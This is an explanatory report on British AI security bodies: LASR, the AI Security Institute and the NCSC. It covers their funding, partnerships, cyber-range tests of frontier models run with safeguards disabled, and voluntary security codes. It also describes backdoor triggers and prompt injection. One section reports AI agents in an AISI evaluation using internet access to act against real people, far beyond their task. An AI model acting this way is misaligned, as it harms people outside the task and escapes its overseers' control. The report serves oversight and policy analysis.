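Oxford has the largest publicly described academic role among the partners. Five departments (computer science, engineering science, mathematics, physics and statistics) supervise a first group of ten doctoral students, who study the security of AI and machine learning. Oxford named David De Roure academic director of its part of LASR. The university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which studies how well countries protect themselves, researches weaknesses in AI supply chains and how prepared governments are. This work is closer to policy research than to the study of individual attacks, and could help ministers decide where to spend money.

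The Alan Turing Institute has its own team of LASR researchers. According to Plexal's *LASR work commences*, they planned to study weaknesses in AI models, ways of detecting interference with them, and safeguards against malicious use. Interference can be very difficult to detect because a tampered model may pass every ordinary test and misbehave only when a particular word or image appears in its input. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it by chance, so researchers also look for signs of tampering in the model's internal calculations.

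At Queen's University Belfast, LASR works through the Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT), which planned to add a workshop for AI and cyber security to its existing research hub. When LASR began work, the centre's deputy director, Paul Miller, gave two examples of its current research. One was on AI models that detect malicious software. Such a model learns from examples of harmful and harmless programs, and an attacker can try altering a harmful program until the model accepts it. The attacker can only make changes that keep the program working, and defenders can make use of that limit. CSIT was trying to make these detectors reliable against such altered programs.

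Miller's other example was the formal verification of AI models in autonomous vehicles. Formal verification mathematically proves that a system will stay within certain limits for every input of a given kind, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. An engineer might prove, for instance, that no change in brightness up to a certain level can make a car's vision model misread a stop sign. The proof would cover only the conditions the engineer specified, so it might not apply to a muddy sign. CSIT was already doing both kinds of work when LASR started, so neither is evidence of what LASR's money achieved.

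Plexal is a company in east London that runs innovation programmes for government and industry. It brings companies into LASR, runs competitions for them and manages a shared workspace. It also tries to help researchers sell their results, because the government wanted LASR to support economic growth as well as national security.

The public descriptions give much less detail about the government partners. GCHQ and the NCSC are members, and Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025) reports that GCHQ's director took part in a LASR discussion at the RSA Conference, a large cyber security event in San Francisco. That shows interest at the top of the agency, but not how many of its staff work on LASR or what they do, and Dstl's contribution is even less clear.

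Oxford's list of partners included DSIT, AISI's department at the time, but not AISI itself. In January 2025 the science minister, Vallance, told Parliament that AISI was collaborating with LASR and the NCSC and coordinating with them "where there are shared objectives" (*Laboratory for AI Security Research*, 2025). A month later Kyle said that AISI would work with LASR and Dstl and build on the NCSC's expertise (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Neither minister explained how the bodies would divide the work or avoid duplicating research.

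### Who chooses the research

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office leads LASR, which puts the laboratory under the foreign secretary, who is also responsible for GCHQ. Doughty (2024), then a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in *Laboratory for AI Security Research* that several parts of government had developed the idea together and had designed LASR to inform the work of every relevant department.

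Doughty said that officials would work closely with industry and academia to define research priorities. He suggested that the research might cover what AI security means for critical national infrastructure and how the country could improve its cyber security to take account of AI. He did not say who would decide if the partners disagreed, or how the agencies would pass on what they knew. When an MP asked whether LASR would be running in time to inform the government's Strategic Defence Review, Doughty replied only that it had "only just started its work" and would inform many aspects of what government does.

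Other partners also have some influence over the research. According to LASR, companies' experience of real threats and gaps helps to guide it. The Turing Institute selects projects by academics elsewhere, and Oxford's departments supervise their own students. The government departments that fund LASR probably have the most say, but the partners describe their cooperation too generally for an outsider to trace a question from the person who asked it to the team that studied it.

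Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to run, as well as harder for outsiders to see. Intelligence officers can discuss secret material in detail only with people who have security clearance, and the public descriptions don't show how many of LASR's academics have it. The agencies could also give a team a general problem without explaining where it came from, as in the electricity example. This would protect their sources, but the researchers might solve a slightly different problem from the one the agencies had in mind, without anyone being able to tell them.

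### Where the money has gone

In May 2025, six months after the launch, McFadden (2025) reported on LASR's progress at the government's annual cyber security conference. In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, he said that LASR had funded ten doctorates at Oxford, nine researchers at the Turing Institute, and research at eight other universities, including Queen's University Belfast and Lancaster. He also announced a further £7 million for research "over the next financial year", which could mean the financial year that had started in April or the one after it.

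The two sums come to £15.22 million, which is a small budget for a national laboratory. By comparison, Jarvis announced £90 million in April 2026 to improve cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. Ten doctoral students would take only about £1.6 million of the £15.22 million over four years, if each costs about £40,000 a year in fees, living expenses and equipment. The rest has to support the Turing Institute's team, the other universities, Plexal's programmes and any classified work, and the two announcements do not show how the government divided it. LASR's funding after the £7 million is also unclear from the public record.

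It is hard to judge whether the catalytic model has worked. In the same speech, McFadden announced a partnership with Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, but he did not say whether the company would contribute cash. Companies can also provide engineers, equipment or advice, which may help a small research team more than a modest grant would. But the government had hoped that its first £8.22 million would attract investment from industry, and the next sum McFadden announced came from taxpayers.

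Much of the speech was about the growth of Britain's cyber security industry as a whole. McFadden said the country was already the world's third largest exporter of cyber security products and services, and could become for cyber security what Lloyd's of London had been for shipping insurance. The UK government's *Cyber sector is target for growth as Government supports businesses* lists LASR's £7 million beside £4.5 million to help companies sell microprocessors with stronger memory protection. LASR's aims of security and growth will often support each other, but they can also conflict, because the most useful result for national security might be a free method that everyone can copy, or a finding that a popular kind of product doesn't work.

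### How companies take part

LASR's first programme for companies, LASR Validate, opened about a month after the launch. Small and medium-sized firms had until 25 February 2025 to apply, and the chosen firms worked with researchers and public bodies to test and apply their ideas.

Cisco became LASR's first "technology partner" that spring. Cisco and Plexal then ran a competition for small companies working on the security of AI agents. During the ten-week programme, participants built a product and tested whether it worked. Cisco offered them funding, mentoring, desks in London and a secure testbed, a controlled system where developers can try out attacks and defences without harming anyone.

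One theme of the competition was how agents find, identify and cooperate with each other. If a hospital's purchasing agent orders medicines from a supplier's agent, for example, each must verify that the other is genuine and that a person with the right authority has approved the transaction. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, but a certificate cannot show that an agent is acting within its instructions or that nobody has hijacked it since it started running.

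Plexal and Cisco later ran a second competition, on AI supply chains. Plexal asked for ways to deploy and monitor AI "at the edge" in critical national infrastructure, meaning on devices near the machinery, such as a controller in an electricity substation, instead of in a distant data centre. These devices can be hard to update, and an intruder may be able to reach them physically. Plexal also wanted ways to establish where AI components came from and whether a model had stayed intact throughout its life.

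It is hard to trace how a model was made. The cryptographic hash that the 2023 guidelines recommend can reveal later tampering, but not whether the maker trained the model on poisoned data. Many companies also adapt a model that another company had already adapted from a third company's work. A buyer would need reliable records from all three to trust the final version, and the smallest may not have kept any.

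LASR's website also lists a competition on the security of AI infrastructure, meaning the computers, networks and access controls that AI depends on. LASR gives application deadlines in early March 2026 for the competitions on agents and infrastructure, and on 16 July 2026 for the one on supply chains.

Ten weeks is long enough to build a prototype and find obvious faults, but too short to show that a defence will hold against determined attackers who have time to study it. This matters particularly for agents. The NCSC has warned buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, but a competition connected to the NCSC could give a young company more credibility than its product deserves. LASR could reduce this risk by publishing how each product performed in the testbed, including the failures.

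### Results so far

The clearest published result of LASR's work with industry is a white paper, *AI Supply Chain Security: From Visibility to Action*, which Cisco wrote with Plexal and government partners and presented around the time of the CYBERUK conference in April 2026. Dunne (2026), who runs Cisco's defence and national security business in the UK, argued in *Securing the Future* that organisations need to move from seeing what is in their AI supply chains to acting on it. The white paper may well help buyers, but it is advice from a company that sells security products and does not have the same standing as independent research.

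LASR also showed some of its academic work to specialists less than a year after its launch. Its projects were on display at side events during a conference that the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2025) held in Oxford from 29 September to 1 October 2025.

Outsiders have a harder time finding the research. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* describes three areas (supply chains, agents and infrastructure), which are also the subjects of the company competitions. It names no papers and gives no experimental results. An undated version of LASR's home page has placeholder Latin text where it should describe opportunities at Oxford, the Turing Institute and Queen's. The researchers may still have published work, since academics normally publish under the names of their universities and may mention a funder only in a note at the end.

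The doctoral students have had little time to produce research. Even those who started in early 2025 would not normally finish before 2028, although machine learning students often publish well before they complete their degrees. LASR has not yet publicly advertised for a second group, and according to its website in 2026, no doctoral places were open.

Cisco and the NCSC also promised a demonstrator in north-west England, where visitors could see how scientists and companies manage the risks of AI. LASR describes the demonstrator as future work on an undated page, and it is unclear from LASR's pages whether it has opened.

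Doughty said in December 2024 that "most of LASR's work will be classified", so the doctorates, competitions and white paper could be the smaller part of its work. But two of its three main academic partners are universities, which depend on open publication, and its company programmes exist to put products on the market. If most of the work is classified, it probably takes place inside government or in teams that the public announcements do not describe.

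### Is it a laboratory?

LASR is a partnership of at least ten universities and institutes, several government bodies and a company. McFadden's announcement of "a new Laboratory for AI Security Research at the University of Oxford" had suggested a single place with its own scientists. The partnership's one shared site is the LASR Hub, Plexal's workspace in Stratford, east London, which offers free desks, monitors, whiteboards and meeting space to people who work on AI and security. The hub is an office rather than a place built for experiments, though it sounds useful for meeting people.

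A single building may not matter much, because most AI security research needs computers, data and skilled people rather than one enormous machine, as in particle physics. The government could start paying researchers at existing universities within months, instead of spending years on construction and recruitment. The researchers also stay close to colleagues in other subjects, such as statisticians, who may see a flaw in a defence that a security engineer would miss.

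LASR's small scale is a more serious problem. The posts McFadden counted in May 2025 add up to 19, ten of them for students, plus an unknown number at the eight other universities. Oxford's ten students are spread across five departments. Groups this small can produce excellent papers, since a single good idea can expose a weakness in a model used by millions of people. But they would struggle to repeat experiments across many large models, maintain shared tools for years or respond quickly to a new kind of attack.

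To work as a single laboratory, LASR would need a common programme in which teams build on one another's results. For example, the Turing Institute might find a new way of detecting tampered models, which Belfast could then test on malware detectors while Plexal looked for a company to build it into a product. The partners have set up meetings and competitions that could make this possible, but from what they have made public, LASR looks more like a research fund combined with a business support programme. That judgement would change if LASR had a substantial classified team at its centre.

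### Has intelligence shaped the research?

Intelligence could have influenced LASR's work through its partners, but the list of partners does not show that it did. GCHQ and the NCSC are partners, both were due to collaborate with Cisco, and government partners contributed to the white paper. LASR also says that the government works with companies to turn knowledge of AI security into tools for civilian and military use. Any of these contacts would let an official steer a project towards a threat that researchers could not see for themselves.

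LASR's choice of subjects is the best public evidence that its research draws on intelligence knowledge, but it is weak evidence. LASR was right to concentrate on agents, as the incidents in the summer of 2026 showed. If its website's dates are correct, its competition on agents closed before those incidents and before the Five Eyes agencies published their advice on agents in May. That could reflect good intelligence, but AI companies had been selling agents for some time, and plenty of researchers without access to secrets were also worried about them. Supply chains were an even more obvious choice, since the malicious PyTorch package had shown the danger publicly in 2022 and the 2023 guidelines dealt with it at length.

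An open research programme with no intelligence partners might therefore have chosen the same three areas. The agencies' influence could lie in details the public cannot see, such as which kinds of model a team examines or which projects the partners turn down. It could also come after publication, if GCHQ uses a method on a problem the researchers never hear about. Both would be valuable, but there would be little evidence of either in papers or competition announcements.

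The government could provide better evidence without exposing its sources. Once a threat had become public, officials could describe how earlier intelligence had led LASR to study it and what the researchers found. The government already declassifies related material. In the speech announcing the extra £7 million, McFadden released an intelligence assessment that AI would make cyber attacks more frequent and intense, but he did not connect it to any of LASR's projects.

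## The AI Security Institute's case, and how its technical reach compares

Outsiders cannot see how much secret intelligence has shaped LASR's research. AISI is easier to judge, because it names many of the models it tests and publishes their scores. Its case is that the state needs its own scientists to find out what frontier models can do, and that these scientists work best in a civilian body close to the AI industry.

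### From taskforce to security institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team the government formed in 2023 to give ministers their own expertise on the most capable models. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

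Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to put more emphasis on crime and national security. It still covers a much wider range of subjects than the NCSC. For instance, it tests what models can do in chemistry and biology, and has published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

By 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. DSIT called it the world's leading government capability for research on AI safety and security. This is not an independent assessment, but few governments have anything comparable.

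DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations", which would have been a cut after inflation. The government changed this plan in October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing. It announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put AISI's share at an additional £120 million. Spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, this would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

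### Why a civilian institute?

An AI company knows more than anyone else about its own model, but it also wants to sell that model. It chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. A public institute has no product to launch, and it can run the same test on several companies' models.

This argument would apply equally well to a testing team inside GCHQ. Officials had placed the NCSC there because GCHQ had the scarce skills and the data. But in frontier AI, companies have most of the scarce skills, as well as the models. AISI has recruited from those companies, and Geoffrey Irving, one of its early senior scientists, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. GCHQ requires its staff to be British citizens and to pass demanding security vetting, which would exclude many people in this international field.

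AISI's case also rests on publication. IT staff at a hospital or a small manufacturer can read its account of what a model did to a simulated network, but they will never see a classified assessment. Other researchers can also check and reuse the institute's methods. AISI gives away Inspect, its tool for testing AI models, and DSIT says the software has become an international reference point.

A civilian institute has weaknesses too. It needs companies to keep cooperating, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Its scientists also see less of real attackers than an intelligence agency's staff do, so they need outside help to make a simulated network realistic.

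### Access by agreement

AISI gets unreleased models because their developers agree to provide them. By 2026 it had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT, and had expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. In an early example of this testing, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

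Companies can have little time to act on AISI's findings. Constantin reports that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days and ended on 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. A few days may be enough for a company to restrict who can use a feature, but hardly enough to retrain a model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky cyber security requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It is unclear how much AISI's findings influenced these measures.

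For its most demanding cyber tests, AISI uses versions of models with their safeguards reduced or switched off. The public version of a model will normally refuse to break into a network, and testers can learn something about the safeguard from that refusal, but very little about what the model could do without it. That capability matters because users find ways round safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. These tests therefore measure the danger if safeguards fail, and they overstate what an ordinary customer can do.

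AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model, remove its safeguards, allow more time or postpone a release. If a company ignored its findings, AISI could tell ministers or the public. It also depends on companies' cooperation to compare models. All three models in its December 2026 results came from OpenAI, and AISI said it expected to test other developers' models later. Those developers may not have refused any request, but for now outsiders cannot rank their models against OpenAI's on that test.

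Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, so AISI can test them without permission. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These results are particularly useful because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can strip out its safeguards.

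### When AISI's own test went wrong

Removing safeguards also makes testing more dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had connected the agents to the internet to give them the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used the connection against real targets. The affected tests included cyber-range evaluations of OpenAI's models with reduced safeguards.

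AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before restarting them, it tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after help from the NCSC.

The incident somewhat weakens the case for a separate civilian institute. AISI had hired people who understood frontier models very well, but keeping a dangerous program inside a test network is a traditional security task, and the NCSC's parent agency has decades of experience with hostile software. AISI deserves some credit for reporting its own failure, since a secret agency might have found it easier not to.

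### How a cyber range test works

AISI has measured models' hacking skills since 2023, first by asking them questions and then through capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

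Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation. A real attacker has to find a way through many machines, and a mistake on one of them may only become obvious hours later. To test whether a model can carry out this kind of attack, AISI's engineers build a simulated network called a cyber range. They place the model on one of its computers and give it a goal. The model issues commands and uses the results to choose the next ones, without human help, until it reaches the goal or uses up its allotted tokens. AISI repeats the test because the same model may take a different route each time.

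One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score for how far it got.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might have had better results.

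Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A newer version later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains went beyond one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

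The networks were easy targets in some respects. The engineers had built in weaknesses, nobody was defending the networks, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation, and said it would have to build harder ranges to test this.

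### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges so far, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team tested whether a model could find its own way into a network that experts had designed to be secure. The engineers planted no route for the attacker. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its security.

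The company's corporate, management and research systems each have their own Active Directory forest. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest is a separate installation of it, so an intruder who controls one should not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work. The network also signs or encrypts internal traffic and runs software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

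Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no username or password for the company's systems. Its goal was to take control of the Windows machines in the research section. To prove it had done so, it had to obtain the hash of the chief administrator's password, a scrambled version that Windows stores and that an attacker can often use instead of the password. AISI gave the models no other instructions on how to do this.

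GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although AISI accepted that the model might have done better with more time or different prompts. Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability under these conditions, because a model with a 75% success rate would achieve them only about 3% of the time.

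The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9 pointed out that the five months were spent building the test. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

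The way the models succeeded may matter more than their speed, because a checklist of known techniques is less help to defenders against an attacker that invents new ones. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

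### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. The institute stressed that it had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public.

A misconfigured router also let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the company, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described this as starting from assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The results are therefore much better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

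The engineers had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects some stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have made the task easier, since the goal was to obtain a login secret. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so fixes for some of their flaws may have been available by the time of the test.

The range's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team to investigate alerts, disconnect a computer or change a password. This was probably the most important difference from a well-run company. In the median run, a team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's results cannot show whether the model would have avoided detection or whether defenders would have reacted in time.

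Other conditions made the task harder or understated what the models could do, so AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access and could not look up recent research. A human expert could have steered them away from dead ends. A real company with cloud services, careless users and forgotten old machines would offer more ways in, though it would also be larger and more confusing.

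The results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, but it simulated one small company, so it provides little evidence about the first.

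### Resources compared

AISI publishes more about its resources than the other two bodies. The LASR figures in the table below are separate grants, and the public record does not show how many years they cover, so they cannot be read as annual budgets. AISI's staff figures count its own employees, while LASR's count research posts that it funds elsewhere. The NCSC's recent publications include *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat up to 2028. It has also added a chapter on AI to its list of unsolved research problems.

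| | AISI | LASR | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest budget | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Grants of £8.22 million (2024) and £7 million (2025) | Unknown |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | 19 research posts counted in May 2025, ten of them for students; total unknown | Unknown |
| Computing power | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Unknown | Unknown |
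| Access to classified threat information | Unknown | Yes for its intelligence partners; unknown for most of its researchers | Yes, as part of GCHQ |
| Published output | Test results for named models, technical reports, a trends report and free testing software | A white paper with Cisco and short descriptions of its research areas | Guidance, threat assessments, an annual review and warnings based on incidents |

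AISI's planned budget for a single year is almost four times LASR's two known grants combined. Even allowing for the uncertainty about dates, AISI can afford work that LASR cannot, such as spending five months on one simulated network. The NCSC's cells are blank, but it can draw on GCHQ, which may have more specialists and more computers than either AISI or LASR.

Computing power is probably not a major constraint on range tests, since twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. The model itself and people who can build a convincing network are harder to obtain. Computing power would matter more if LASR's researchers wanted to train large models with hidden faults and then look for ways to detect them.

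### How the three bodies work together

AISI and the NCSC have the closest working relationship. The NCSC advised on AISI's harder ranges and reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so its knowledge of how organisations defend themselves helped shape the obstacles the models faced. It then helped AISI secure its testing after the August incident. The two have also written joint advice on how defenders can prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves.

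AISI and NCSC both published their responses to the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. AISI explained what the models had done, while NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* covered the consequences for everyone else. NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

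AISI also does some defensive work of its own. In a two-week exercise, it used frontier models to look for errors in a test copy of its research platform. The models found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps departments respond to threats, carried out a similar exercise with AISI's help.

AISI's place in LASR is much less clear. Ministers said in 2025 that the two would collaborate, but there is little public evidence of joint work. The outside organisations that helped with Zero Energy were SpecterOps and the NCSC.

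The two overlap less than the trade press feared when LASR launched. AISI uses its ranges to measure attacks made with AI, whereas most of LASR's published research is about attacks on AI. Their work is closest when AISI tests safeguards, because a person who persuades a model to ignore its safeguards is attacking an AI system. AISI could pass the weaknesses it finds to LASR's researchers, who would have years to look for a general defence. LASR's teams could send promising defences back to AISI to test on frontier models that most universities cannot obtain. This exchange would be a sensible use of both organisations, and the government could make it easier to judge by publishing an example.

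### Models and real attacks

The claim that AISI has deeper reach into models is well supported. It can test them before release and without safeguards, and it can compare them on a series of increasingly difficult tests. There is no public evidence that the NCSC or LASR has such access, although a classified GCHQ programme could. But AISI sees only the version a company provides, for as long as the company allows, and its range tests measure what a model does but don't show why.

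The NCSC is better placed than the AI Security Institute to know about real attacks. Victims report incidents to it, its staff help handle the serious ones, and it can combine the victims' reports with GCHQ's intelligence. An incident handler and a data scientist helped write its November warning about AI-assisted attacks. They named Artex as the attack software receiving the most attention. Alexander Martin writes that Artex reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission. They also reported that some attackers were buying access to AI models from illegal resellers, which a test in a simulated network could not have revealed.

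Real incidents can also correct the impression a test gives. On 3 November, British officials said that AI was helping companies find and fix far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Someone who had seen only AISI's scores might have assumed that attacks were already rising just as fast.

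But the NCSC sees attacks late and incompletely. A victim has to notice an intrusion and report it, and the traces on a network may not show whether a person or an AI model chose each step. The companies that run closed models can see misuse in their own records, which the NCSC cannot normally inspect. A skilled state attacker running a model on its own computers might leave little evidence that any of them could find, though perhaps GCHQ could.

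AISI and the NCSC are therefore observing different stages of the same problem. In November the attackers the NCSC observed were using cheap models against familiar weaknesses, while in AISI's range the best models were inventing techniques against a hardened network. AISI's tests of open-weight models give a rough idea of the time between these stages. If open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, criminals could have a freely available equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. That estimate is based on earlier models, and the gap could be longer after an advance this large.

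## Does voluntary guidance change how AI is built?

If criminals may have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, companies building AI products have little time to secure those products. The NCSC can advise these companies but cannot make them follow its advice. Politicians, officials and software makers have argued for years about whether such advice works, and the same argument now applies to AI.

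The UK government has been the main supporter of the voluntary route. In May 2024 its paper *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary Code of Practice, which would then form the basis of a global technical standard. Supporters expect a standard to spread through contracts. A hospital cannot easily judge the security of a language model, but it can ask suppliers to show that they meet a standard. A supplier that wants the contract then has to comply, even though no law requires it.

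Some of the largest software companies have resisted going beyond voluntary guidance. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making software makers liable for insecure products, arguing that this would stifle innovation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*.

The critics include a parliamentary committee and a senior NCSC official. In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee said that the lack of liability for software vendors was among the most pressing risks to Britain's economic and national security. It urged ministers to make a parallel voluntary code for general software legally binding, with penalties for companies that broke it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote the same year that "we know how to build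 secure products and services", but that companies had too little commercial reason to do so.

If Whitehouse is right, the firms that adopt voluntary guidance will mostly be those that need it least. A company with a large security team already does most of what the guidance recommends, so adopting it takes little extra work. A small company hurrying to release a product may lose no sales by ignoring it. Some of the largest AI companies helped to write the 2023 guidelines, so their compliance would be weak evidence that the guidelines had changed how they build AI.

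Britain has already tried voluntary guidance for smart devices such as doorbells and baby monitors. The government published a voluntary code in 2018, and it became a European standard two years later. Since 2024 the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has imposed basic security requirements on the makers of these devices. Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that the code gave Parliament wording that industry already knew, while critics can point out that ministers still decided they had to legislate.

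### From consultation to European standard

DSIT, which was then in charge of AI policy, received 123 responses to its 2024 consultation, mostly from organisations. Its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80% of respondents supported the two-part plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each of the 12 draft principles. However, the code is voluntary, so a company could support it without following it.

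A trade association may send one response on behalf of hundreds of firms. techUK (2024), which represents the British technology industry, told the government that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The Code covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. It deals with attacks on AI. The consultation had left AI safety, and attacks made with AI, to other parts of government. The last principle in the draft was to monitor a system's behaviour. The final Code added a thirteenth principle, on the safe disposal of data and models. The Code therefore has five phases, the four in the 2023 guidelines and one for the end of a system's life.

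At the launch, DSIT (2025) said it would submit the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and later update it to match the resulting standard. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025, less than three months after the Code. The government's implementation guide, which gives examples of how to comply, was to become a companion report, TR 104 128, according to Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*.

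In December 2025 ETSI turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that this gave it more authority, because national standards organisations had reviewed the text and voted to approve it. National bodies then adopt European Standards as their own, and Estonia's version took effect on 31 December.

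The first part of the supporters' argument has therefore proved correct. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade body techUK, traces the standard to both the UK Code and the 2023 guidelines. Voluntary advice from the NCSC and CISA became a European Standard in about two years.

EN 304 223 is still a voluntary standard. Under EU law, a product that meets some standards is presumed to meet a particular law as well. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223. A company that follows the standard may become more secure and win customers more easily, but it does not gain that legal presumption.

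### What an auditor can check

The standard is much easier to audit than the 2023 guidelines. ETSI (2025) divided the 13 principles into 72 "trackable" ones. The Code names the groups responsible for each principle, such as developers, system operators, and the people who control the data. It uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Because the Code is voluntary, its requirements bind only organisations that choose to comply, but customers can check a supplier's claim of compliance against them.

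The 2023 guidelines advised organisations to make their staff aware of threats to AI. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, an organisation's cyber security training "shall include AI security content". An auditor can check this by asking to see the course and a list of the people who took it.

The Code is also more precise about testing than the guidelines. It requires developers to test the security of what they release, and operators to test a system before they deploy it. For the home insurer whose assistant answers customers' emails, an auditor could therefore ask both the AI company and the insurer for their results. Like the guidelines, the Code doesn't set a pass mark for tests.

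Cryptographic hashes, which reveal tampering with a file, are the easiest of the three to check. The guidelines already recommended them, and the Code requires developers to publish hashes for any model components they share. An auditor can download a model, compute its hash and compare it with the published one within minutes.

An audit of this kind can establish that a company took the right steps, but not that its product will withstand an attack. The difference is large for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

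### Later joint guidance

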